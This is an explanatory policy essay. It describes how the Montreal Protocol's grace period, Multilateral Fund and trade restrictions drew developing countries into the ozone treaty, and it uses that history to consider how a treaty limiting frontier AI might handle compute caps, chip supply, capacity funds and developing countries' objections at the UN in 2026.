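# Grace periods and differentiated obligations for developing countries in AI agreements

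## How the ozone treaty gave developing countries extra time

A grace period in a treaty is a fixed time during which a party may delay obligations that already bind others. The best-known example is in the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, which governments agreed on 16 September 1987 and which took effect on 1 January 1989. Developing countries that joined could delay the required cuts in these substances for ten years. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the treaty now has 198 parties. The delay does not fully explain this participation, because the parties also restricted trade with countries that had not joined and later paid for much of the conversion away from these substances in poorer countries.

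An agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems would face a problem that the ozone negotiators also faced. A few states do most of the activity that needs limiting, and the others have reason to ask why they should stop before they have properly started. A grace period is one possible answer, but whether it would suit AI depends on the details of how the ozone version worked, including the arithmetic.

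### What the Montreal Protocol controls

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are man-made compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Chemists developed them in 1928 as a less hazardous coolant for household refrigerators. By the middle of the century, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), manufacturers used them widely in air conditioners, plastics and aerosols such as hair spray. CFCs are stable enough to drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. With less ozone, more UV-B radiation reaches the ground and causes more skin cancers and cataracts.

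In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. That year governments also adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty in which they promised to cooperate and to negotiate measures later. They agreed on those measures in the 1987 Montreal Protocol. At the time, the United States alone accounted for about a third of the world's CFC production and consumption.

The parties agreed to cut production and consumption. Emissions do the damage, but they are hard to attribute to a country in a given year, since a refrigerator may leak its gas long after it leaves the factory. Consumption has a technical meaning in the treaty:

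consumption = production + imports − exports

The ozone treaty counts a country's consumption of CFCs as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 10,000 tonnes in a year, imports 2,000 and exports 5,000 has consumed 7,000 tonnes, regardless of what happened to the gas. A country with no CFC plant consumes whatever it imports. Officials therefore need figures only from customs and a small number of factories, and don't have to track products such as spray cans. Parties multiply the quantity of each substance by a factor for how much ozone it destroys, and the sum is the treaty's "calculated level".

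### Article 5 in 1987

Article 5 sets the treaty's rule for developing countries. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes both the original and amended versions of the treaty, and the 1987 wording of UNEP's *Article 5* is short enough to examine clause by clause.

Only developing countries could qualify for the extra time, and only if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person per year. For a country of 100 million people, the limit was 30,000 tonnes a year. A country could meet this condition either on the day the Protocol took effect for it or at any later time within ten years of the Protocol first taking effect.

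A country that qualified could delay each control measure by ten years "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". Article 5 does not define that phrase. Its plain meaning is use at home, which would cover refrigerators for the country's own households but not a new export industry.

During the delay, the country's consumption still had to stay at or below 0.3 kilograms per person, the same limit that determined which countries qualified.

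When the ten years ran out, the country had to start cutting its consumption by set percentages of a baseline. For developed countries, the baseline was consumption in 1986, the year before the treaty was signed. An Article 5 party (a developing country entitled to the delay) used its average annual consumption for 1995 to 1997 or 0.3 kilograms per head, whichever was lower. In 1987, those years were still eight to ten years away. Suppose the country of 100 million people consumed 10,000 tonnes when it joined and averaged 20,000 tonnes a year in 1995–97. Its cuts would be measured from 20,000 tonnes, twice its starting level. Its highest possible baseline was 30,000 tonnes. Setting the baseline in the future benefits a country that expects its consumption to grow, but it also gives that country a reason to increase consumption faster before the baseline years arrive.

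In the 1987 text, the parties undertook to "facilitate" access to substitute chemicals and technology, and to facilitate subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for them, but they named no sums and set up no institution. At their London meeting in 1990, they created the Multilateral Fund, which covers agreed extra costs of compliance in developing countries.

Many countries using the delay also needed to import CFCs, because they made none themselves, and the big producers were closing their plants. The parties therefore let producers in developed countries exceed their own limits to meet the basic domestic needs of Article 5 parties. Under the current text of UNEP's *Article 2A*, a developed country had to stop producing CFCs for its own purposes in 1996, but each year it could still produce the average amount it had made for Article 5 parties' needs in 1995–97. That allowance fell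 to 80 per cent of the average in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010. From 2005 onwards, the allowance shrank on the same dates and by the same proportions as the buyers' own limits.

### Why ten years became fourteen

A control schedule is a treaty's dated steps for lowering what each party may produce or consume. UNEP's *Annex A* gives the two schedules for CFCs, which differ in both their steps and their dates.

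| Step | Developed countries | Article 5 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at baseline | 1 July 1989 | 1 July 1999 |
| 50 per cent cut | no such step | 1 January 2005 |
| 75 per cent cut | 1 January 1994 | no such step |
| 85 per cent cut | no such step | 1 January 2007 |
| Full phase-out | 1 January 1996 | 1 January 2010 |

The country in the example, with its baseline of 20,000 tonnes, would have held at that level from mid-1999, dropped to 10,000 tonnes in 2005 and 3,000 in 2007, and stopped in 2010. Both groups could ask for exemptions for uses the parties agreed were essential.

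Developing countries' freeze on CFCs came ten years after that of richer states, as the 1987 text provided, but their phase-out came fourteen years after. In London in June 1990, the parties had agreed to end CFC production and consumption in 2000. Richer states later moved their own deadline up to 1996, while the deadline for developing countries stayed at 2010. Had the ten-year delay been counted from 1996, developing countries would have had to stop in 2006.

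In the version now in force, UNEP's *Article 5* gives developing countries ten extra years to comply with "the control measures adopted by the Second Meeting of the Parties in London". Under an earlier paragraph of the same article, any tightening after London would not apply to these countries until the parties had reviewed their situation, including whether money and technology had reached them. The review was due by 1995, and after it the parties kept London as the reference point. The London steps fell in 1995, 1997 and 2000, so the dates for developing countries are 2005, 2007 and 2010.

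Drafters of a grace period have to decide whether the delay runs from a fixed schedule or moves with developed countries' deadlines, a choice that is easy to overlook. Under a fixed schedule, developing countries' deadlines stay the same when developed countries speed up, so a factory owner in a developing country can plan around those dates. In the ozone case, the fixed schedule allowed four more years of CFC use than a floating ten-year delay would have.

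The amended Article 5 also contains protections that the 1987 version lacked. The parties accepted in writing that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on the promised finance and technology. A developing country covered by the article may notify the treaty's secretariat if it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because that help was inadequate. The other parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and they may not start non-compliance procedures against the country until they decide. A separate clause lets a country report that it cannot obtain enough CFCs during the grace period.

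The extra time did not exempt developing countries from the treaty's obligations. The Stimson Center quotes UNEP as saying that developed and developing countries alike have "binding, time-targeted, and measurable commitments". Lawyers call such arrangements differentiated obligations, meaning duties under one agreement that differ between groups of states in content, timing or both. Both groups eventually had to cut CFCs to zero, but on different dates and from different baselines. The parties later wrote separate schedules for other chemicals, including the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) that they added in 2016.

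### Where AI agreements stand in late 2026

No treaty in force limits how anyone builds or runs a frontier model, meaning an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The closest to binding law is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Only the European Union had ratified it, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, explains that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU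 is not a member state. Even in force, the convention would not limit the size or power of a model.

Governments at the United Nations have so far mostly created forums for discussing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The Dialogue's second meeting is due in New York on 3–4 May 2027. In September 2026 President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a framework convention on AI safety, the type of instrument the ozone negotiators began with in Vienna (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). On 23 November 2026, at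 a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). The summit itself did not aim at a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

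Other commitments are voluntary or bilateral. In September 2026 President Trump gathered AI executives to sign an accord that rests mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough,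 according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A binding limit on frontier AI is a long way off while Washington holds that position, and a grace period under one is a question of design.

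### What a limit on AI would count

The ozone rules work because officials can count the tonnes of chemicals leaving factories and passing through ports. A limit on frontier AI would also need something to count, but the obvious candidates are very different from CFCs.

Advanced AI chips come closest. Developers install these specialised processors by the thousand in data centres to train and run large models, and the chips are physical goods that pass through customs. Governments already use them as a point of control. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres there. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* adds that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. This is one country's export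 control, and the five states did not negotiate it as a shared limit.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train a model. It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A treaty could forbid training runs above a set figure, or require notice of them. Because there is no stockpile to weigh, inspectors would depend on data-centre records or access to the buildings. Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, since better training methods get more capability out of the same compute.

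The ozone treaty's formula, production plus imports minus exports, carries over fairly well to chips, where it gives the number that a country adds to its stock in a year. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the file that contains them and enough chips can run the model. The formula doesn't work for weights because a country that sends them abroad still has them, unlike a country that exports CFCs, so there is nothing to subtract.

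## Deciding what to offer besides time

In late August 1989, two years after governments agreed on the ozone treaty, delegates met in Nairobi to discuss making it stricter. UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) lists 29 parties as attending, eight of them developing countries (Burkina Faso, Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, the Maldives, Mexico, Uganda and Venezuela). Another 18 states that had not joined the treaty also attended, including China, India, Brazil and Argentina. The treaty had included the ten-year delay from the start, but that had not been enough to get those four to join.

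On paper, the delay benefited China and India most. The treaty capped consumption per head, so the national cap rose with population. India had more than 800 million people, and at 0.3 kilograms each it could have consumed over 240,000 tonnes a year during the delay. Talbot's 1992 law journal comment, *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, put India's production in 1990 at 10,000 tons. India could have multiplied its use more than twenty times before the 1999 freeze. A looser cap would have added to an allowance that already far exceeded India's use.

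A delay postpones the cost of complying but still leaves the country to pay it. According to Talbot, the ten-year delay was not enough for China and India, which would not sign without technical and financial support. Both had invested heavily in CFC-based industry. In 1987 a pound of CFC-11, a refrigerant, cost 50 cents, while the projected 1994 price of one substitute, HFC-134a, was $3 a pound, and switching also meant buying new equipment. Developing countries outside the treaty also tended to think that the industrial nations, which had raised the alarm, should bear the whole cost of their joining.

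Several developing countries made the same case in Nairobi, saying they could meet their obligations only with technical and financial aid from developed countries, and asked for a trust fund under UNEP. Some delegations objected to talk of joint economic responsibility for a problem that developed countries had mainly caused. They also complained that only two experts from developing countries had worked on the panel that assessed the economics.

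The parties created the Multilateral Fund in London the following June. On 29 June 1990, the day of the agreement, the *Financial Times* ran a story headlined "Peking Set to Sign Accord on Ozone Layer". China and India both joined after the meeting.

### Time, money and trade

Trade restrictions gave outsiders a third reason to join the treaty, besides the delay and the money. Article 4 restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with states that are not parties. The 1987 text let exports to those states continue until 1 January 1993, and it called for a list of products containing the chemicals so that the parties could restrict trade in those too. In Nairobi, Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, proposed moving the export cut-off from 1993 to 1991, expressly as an incentive to join.

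A country with no CFC factory needed imports to keep its refrigerators running, and it would have lost its suppliers if it stayed outside the treaty. A country that exported refrigerators stood to lose customers. India made CFCs itself, so losing foreign suppliers would have hurt it less than it would have hurt Kenya or Uganda.

A government deciding whether to join could weigh time, money and trade in one sum. Let K be the cost of converting its industry, T the number of years it may wait, and r the yearly rate at which it discounts future costs. Let M be the aid it expects and L the loss it would suffer by staying out, both in today's money. Joining pays if

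K ÷ (1 + r)^T − M < L

Suppose conversion costs $100 million, the discount rate is 5 per cent and the loss from staying out of the treaty is $30 million. With a ten-year delay, the present value of the conversion cost is about $61 million, so the country stays out unless it expects more than $31 million in aid. Without aid, the delay would have to be about 25 years for the country to join. This calculation leaves out the benefit of a thicker ozone layer, because all but the largest countries would get most of that benefit from other countries' cuts whether they joined or not. The figures are invented, but the trade-off is general. A treaty that offers only time has to offer a long delay, and adding money or trade pressure can shorten it.

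Because countries respond to the sum of the inducements, it is also hard to work out afterwards which one mattered. When a country joins, we learn that the three together were enough, but not what each contributed. The Montreal Protocol's 1987 text included both the delay and the trade restrictions, so no government faced one without the other.

The Fund came later, so we can compare participation before and after it. Talbot counted 57 nations that had acceded to the original agreement and 93 behind the London agreement. But much else changed in 1990. The parties replaced a 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out, which made joining more expensive. The export cut-off was only two and a half years away. Each new party also left outsiders with fewer trading partners, which raised L for them. The difference between the two counts therefore includes the effects of these changes as well as any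 effect of the Fund.

The best evidence that the money mattered is what governments said at the time. But they were bargaining, and even a government that meant to join anyway had reason to say it could not afford to. Still, the pattern of who joined is consistent with what they said. The delay and the trade rules were enough for some countries, mostly small users of CFCs but also Mexico and Egypt, but not for the big countries that were building up their own industries.

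Those big countries also had strong bargaining power. Talbot cites an estimate that annual CFC production would have more than doubled if China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed and used the full delay. Developed countries therefore needed them both to join and to convert before the deadline. A grace period alone would not have achieved that, because it gives a country no reason to convert early.

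### How the treaty tied money to duties

*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) describes how the Multilateral Fund worked in its first decade. The parties set it up on an interim basis in London and made it permanent in Copenhagen in 1992. An Executive Committee of 14 states decides what to pay for. The agencies that carry out the work submit proposals, and the Fund's secretariat checks them and returns weak ones before the committee meets.

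At its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme the agencies had put forward because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. DeSombre reports that the agencies were shocked and coordinated better afterwards. Donors are more likely to keep paying if they can see that somebody turns down bad projects.

London also changed who could tighten the rules. The parties can vote to speed up the cuts, and the decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Under the 1987 text, such a vote needed two-thirds of the parties, and those in favour had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. This gave the heaviest users among the parties the most weight. In Nairobi, several developing countries had asked for a veto, so that no decision affecting them could be made without the consent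 of all of them present and voting. They got a weaker but still valuable protection. Since London, the two-thirds must include a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones.

A vote on later decisions matters more to a country with a grace period than to one without, because the country is accepting duties that will bind it in ten years and others could make them harsher in the meantime. Offering such a vote is attractive to a drafter with a small budget because it costs no money, though the richer parties give up some control.

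Paragraphs 5 to 7 of Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol link funding to obligations. In the text UNEP publishes, a developing country that cannot comply because it received inadequate help may give notice at any time, for some or all of its obligations. The notice pauses non-compliance procedures until the parties' next meeting, and the parties may extend the pause.

The cuts remain in force, but the notice temporarily stops the other parties from acting against the country and obliges them to discuss whether they met their own obligations. This gives a poor country some leverage over donors without letting it release itself from the treaty.

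An AI agreement could copy the clause, but probably should not apply it to every duty. Keeping a register of data centres costs money, as does employing customs officers who can recognise advanced chips, but refusing permission for a very large training run costs almost nothing. If the clause covered both kinds of duty, a late payment by a donor could protect a government that had let a developer carry out a forbidden run. That protection would last until the next meeting, perhaps a year away, and the developer could finish the run in a few months. A similar delay was tolerable under the ozone treaty because one country's extra year of CFCs did little damage.

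### A fund for AI capacity

The closest equivalent to a Multilateral Fund for AI is a proposal that the UN Secretary-General made in July 2025, at the General Assembly's request. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have unreliable connectivity and power, little expertise and usually no national AI strategy. Tiers 1 to 3 range from countries running trial projects in health or farming to countries using AI widely. Tier 4 countries train large models of their own.

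The proposed Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of tier 0 countries reach tier 1 in two to four years. It would be guided by a steering committee that includes donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients, and independent technical panels would assess the projects. Governments and philanthropic foundations would provide the core funding, and all contributions would be voluntary.

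The Secretary-General also listed less common ways to raise money. Large technology companies could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Creditors could cancel debt if the debtor spent an equivalent sum on AI capacity. Donors could copy the vaccine bonds that support the Gavi Alliance, which pays for immunisation in poorer countries. Governments make legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against the pledges, and Gavi can spend the proceeds at once. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years of their use.

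The bond idea would suit a grace period best because countries need help well before their deadline, while donors would rather spread out their payments. Binding pledges would also address the concern that led to paragraphs 5 to 7 of the ozone treaty's Article 5, since recipients could see in advance whether the money was coming.

Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026, Guterres proposed a $3 billion fund at a summit in New Delhi (The Tribune, *AI future can’t be dictated by a few countries or billionaires*, 2026). In July, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said the fund would carry over to the Assembly's next session, starting in September, and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026).

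In late November, a UN General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026, citing a UN press release). Russia drafted the text, which calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and leaves out military uses. Russia's deputy envoy said Western opposition was most evident in the discussions on technology sharing and development assistance, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and the envoy was promoting his country's draft, so his account of Western motives deserves caution. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

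None of this money is linked to a limit on AI, and linking them would be awkward because an AI capacity fund would help countries get computing power, which a limit would probably control. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, paid countries to stop using the controlled chemicals.

A rough calculation shows the size of the conflict. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable (the least developed, landlocked developing and small island developing countries). Divided equally among them, $3 billion is about $33 million each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2025 price of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about $500,000, so $33 million would buy roughly 1,000 chips. The paper also estimates that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit its draft treaty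 would place on training. A thousand chips working together at the same efficiency would reach that limit in about 12 days.

No country would get that many chips, because the fund would also pay for skills, data and planning, and the chips need buildings and power. But the example shows that a modest grant could turn a state with nothing to inspect into one with a facility that inspectors must watch. A drafter could address this by making inspection a condition of the grant, or by giving access to computing power without shipping chips.

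### Shared computing power and access to models

The Secretary-General's options include in-kind help from companies, which could provide computing credits at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets. A UN-backed service would match these offers to countries that asked for them. For countries in tiers 0 and 1, he suggested a small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services (computers rented over the internet).

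Cloud credits fit a treaty limit much better than chips do. The hardware stays in data centres that inspectors already visit, and the provider can see roughly how much a customer uses. But the provider can also cut the recipient off. The same UN options treat technological autonomy as a goal and warn that countries without their own capacity may become mere consumers of AI designed elsewhere. A country that fears this will value a rented machine less than one it owns. A treaty could make renting more attractive by guaranteeing supply for a fixed number of years and allowing a cut-off only for a proven breach.

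Access to the models themselves is another possible benefit. Most companies with closed models run them on their own servers, let customers send requests through an API (a connection between programs), and can refuse anyone. A treaty could therefore promise parties access on fair terms and deny it to outsiders. Denying access would not work with models whose developers have published the weights, since anyone with enough chips can run those without permission. Scher and colleagues concede that stopping people from using weights already released is not feasible. Good open models also reduce what a country loses by being shut out of closed ones.

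### Refusing chips to states that stay out

The most detailed AI counterpart to the ozone treaty's trade rules is a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting work towards superintelligence. The draft would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist.

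Article VI of their draft sets a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between parties, with the treaty body tracking the chips, and a presumption of refusal for sales to states outside the agreement. Machines for making chips would be harder to get, even for members. Each transfer would need a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Their reason is that chips last only a few years, while a factory produces them for many, and a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

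Scher and colleagues see the right to own chips without a hostile response from other states as a reason to join. They would at first let non-members keep renting computing power inside member states, under monitoring. They mention that members could later also cut off that rental and API access to models.

In one way this threat is stronger than the ozone version, because far fewer countries can make advanced AI chips than could make CFCs. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A state that lost access could not replace these suppliers by building a plant, as a state refused CFCs might have done. Its existing chips would also wear out or become outdated within a few years, so the loss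 from staying out would grow quickly.

The threat depends on the suppliers acting together, however, and China has an emerging chip industry. If China stayed outside an agreement, or joined but sold to outsiders, states that were refused American designs could buy Chinese chips instead. The ozone parties had a similar worry about large producers outside the treaty, which is one reason they were willing to pay for China and India to join.

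The value of offering chips also depends on what membership would guarantee. The United States already decides who gets advanced American chips, and the licence rules it announced in November 2026 for Singapore, Brazil and three other states apply whether or not those countries cooperate on AI safety. A threat to refuse chips to outsiders will not persuade a government that expects a refusal anyway. It might be persuaded by a promise that members will receive chips and that exporting states may not withdraw supply for unrelated reasons. The presumption of approval in the Scher draft goes some way towards this, but it is weaker than a right because the treaty body could refuse any transfer. A promise would also bind Washington only if Washington gave up some of its present freedom to control exports, which it does not seem ready to do. At the Security Council in September 2026, the White House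 science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

### What a user state would want

A user state here means a country that only uses AI made elsewhere. The ozone treaty had no real equivalent, because nearly every country used CFCs in refrigerators or aerosols. They all faced a cost when the limits took effect, so they all benefited from a delay.

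A ban on very large training runs costs a user state almost nothing, because nobody there is planning such a run. K in the sum above is close to zero, and so is the value of delaying it by ten years. The remaining costs, such as keeping records, checking imports and receiving inspectors, are small, and money covers them better than extra time does. But a state that stayed out of the agreement could lose a lot if members refused to supply it with chips, cloud services and models. Most user states would therefore gain more from a firm promise of supply than from a grace period.

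The poorest countries are a partial exception. Refusing advanced chips to a state with unreliable electricity and no data centre would have little effect on it. The UN reports that 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, and that countries in the two lowest tiers find it extremely hard to get money from private investors. Grants, training and cloud credits would help them more than a right to buy hardware. But they also have the least bargaining power. Rich countries paid into the Multilateral Fund partly because CFC use in big developing countries could have undone their own cuts. A country with no computing power poses no such threat today, so it may have to rely on appeals to fairness, which may raise less money.

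Countries in the middle, with a national data centre and some companies of their own, would care most about steady access to chips. Some of them hope to train large models one day, and a delay keeps that option open, though its value depends on how fast they are moving. The UN's estimate of two to four years covers only the step from tier 0 to tier 1. If each of the four steps to tier 4 took as long, a country starting at the bottom would need 8 to 16 years, and the later steps are surely harder. A ten-year delay would probably run out before such a country could use it, but it would be worth much more to a country already in tier 3. Time is therefore a good offer to the few states close to building advanced AI, and a drafter who wants the others to join will need to offer them supply, money or a vote.

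## Answering the charge that AI limits lock in a divide

Supply, money and votes may make an agreement worth joining, but a government can still object to its rank within it. On 23 September 2026 Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pacing means slowing the development of the most powerful models, as some people in the AI industry had begun to urge. Dar said a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few actors set the pace while restrictions held others back (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

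As an argument, the charge runs like this:

1. A few states already have frontier AI, and the rest do not.
2. A limit on further development freezes states in their present positions.
3. States that arrive later lose the option of catching up.
4. The limit therefore turns a temporary lead into a lasting hierarchy.

### What governments said at the UN

According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate that month, compared with five statements four years earlier. Many speakers from developing countries worried about a divide, but they wanted different responses to it.

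Pakistan accepted that the danger is real. According to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026), Dar took the calls for pacing seriously and welcomed the recognition that competition is driving a race nobody can win safely. But he objected to who decides, and wanted the matter settled under the UN with every state taking part. He also said Pakistan was joining a Chinese initiative for a new AI cooperation organisation as a founding member.

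Nigeria doubted the danger itself. Delivering President Bola Tinubu's address, Vice President Kashim Shettima said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" (allAfrica, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hand and save a life in a surgeon's. He also asked for climate policy that reflects historical responsibility and capacity, which is the usual case for differentiated obligations. He did not make the same request for AI, and a government that sees little reason for limits has little reason to ask for lighter ones.

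India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke of each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem and develop its own models. In the same speech, he complained that "market denial" was undermining the Global South's right to industrialise, according to NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem*. He was talking about industry in general, but the complaint would apply well to a refusal to sell chips.

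Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the Assembly that AI must be governed by "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The Democratic Republic of the Congo wanted more than a say in the rules. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported a capacity fund and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. Its foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, called for technology transfer, training and affordable access, all of which a country could have without building a frontier model.

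These demands can conflict. A treaty could give every state a vote and still forbid India to train a large model, while a treaty that let India train one might do nothing for Bangladesh. Governments also did not divide neatly into rich and poor. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed any regulation in advance. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua published in Global Times.

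### Whether a limit freezes positions

Few people dispute that frontier AI is concentrated. Okolo and Raji trace the gap between countries to schooling, the emigration of skilled people and infrastructure. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), they report that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres, while only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries have access to the internet. They also cite figures that give China 69.7 per cent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 per cent. Patents are a poor guide to who can train a frontier model, since by that measure China would be nearly five times ahead of the United States.

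AI development is concentrated today, but a limit would not necessarily keep it that way. Suppose a leading state's largest training run uses 10²⁷ operations and a latecomer's uses 10²⁵, and both grow fourfold each year. With no limit, the leader stays a hundred times ahead for as long as the trend lasts. If a treaty caps every run at 10²⁷, the leader's runs stop growing and the latecomer reaches the cap in a little over three years, which closes the gap in training compute.

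Suppose the treaty caps new runs at 10²⁵ and lets the leader keep the model it has already trained. The leader then has a model made with a hundred times more compute than anyone else may lawfully use, and a latecomer that has reached the cap can go no further. In this case the charge is correct, and the exemption for old models causes the unfairness. The drafters could remove the unfairness by making the leader retire every model trained above the cap, but its government and companies would resist fiercely. They could also require the leader to offer the model to all parties on equal terms, though the leader would still control the servers.

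Licensing produces a similar result. If a treaty body allows approved developers to exceed the cap, and only existing laboratories have the safety record to win approval, a rule that is neutral on paper favours the states that host those laboratories.

Even a cap that treats everyone alike leaves some of the lead in place. A state with a hundred times more chips can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model, and laboratories that have trained many large models know how to get more out of each operation. The ozone treaty avoided this problem because its limit went to zero, after which it no longer mattered who had made the most CFCs in 1986. An AI cap would be above zero, so states below it would still differ in capability.

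### What a latecomer would lose

Most countries cannot afford to catch up in AI. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027. A government that cannot keep its hospitals supplied with electricity gives up little by promising not to train one.

But the cost of reproducing a given model is likely to fall. If it dropped by two-thirds every year, to take a hypothetical rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1.4 million in six years, which a university could afford. A permanent ban would therefore take more from a poor country than today's prices suggest. Advocates of a limit would cite the same fall as a reason for the ban to cover everyone, since it would put dangerous models within reach of many more states and companies.

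Whether AI limits lock in a divide depends largely on what the treaty measures. If it caps training compute, and better methods reduce the compute needed, a latecomer could eventually match today's best models without exceeding the cap. A limit on what models can do would prevent this. A compute cap is therefore better for latecomers, but it becomes a weaker safety measure each year. Lowering the cap to offset better methods would remove the latecomers' advantage.

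The comparison must also include what would happen without a treaty. Okolo and Raji describe a cycle in which the leading companies attract more talent and money and so extend their lead. If that continues, a latecomer may fall further behind each year even if it remains legally free to build. But Okolo and Raji also name India as a country with significant and growing AI capabilities, and they list Bangalore, Lagos, São Paulo and Jakarta among emerging AI hubs. A limit would therefore deprive India of a real option to build. Lasting dependence is the more pressing fear for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and it could happen with or without a limit.

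A state that signs away its freedom to build also loses bargaining power, because it gives up the kind of threat that helped the big CFC users obtain the Multilateral Fund. It would therefore do well to settle its compensation before signing.

### The nuclear precedent

Diplomats have long worked with a treaty that permanently treats states unequally. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that test. Every other party promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspection.

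In return, the other parties received two promises. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every party, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

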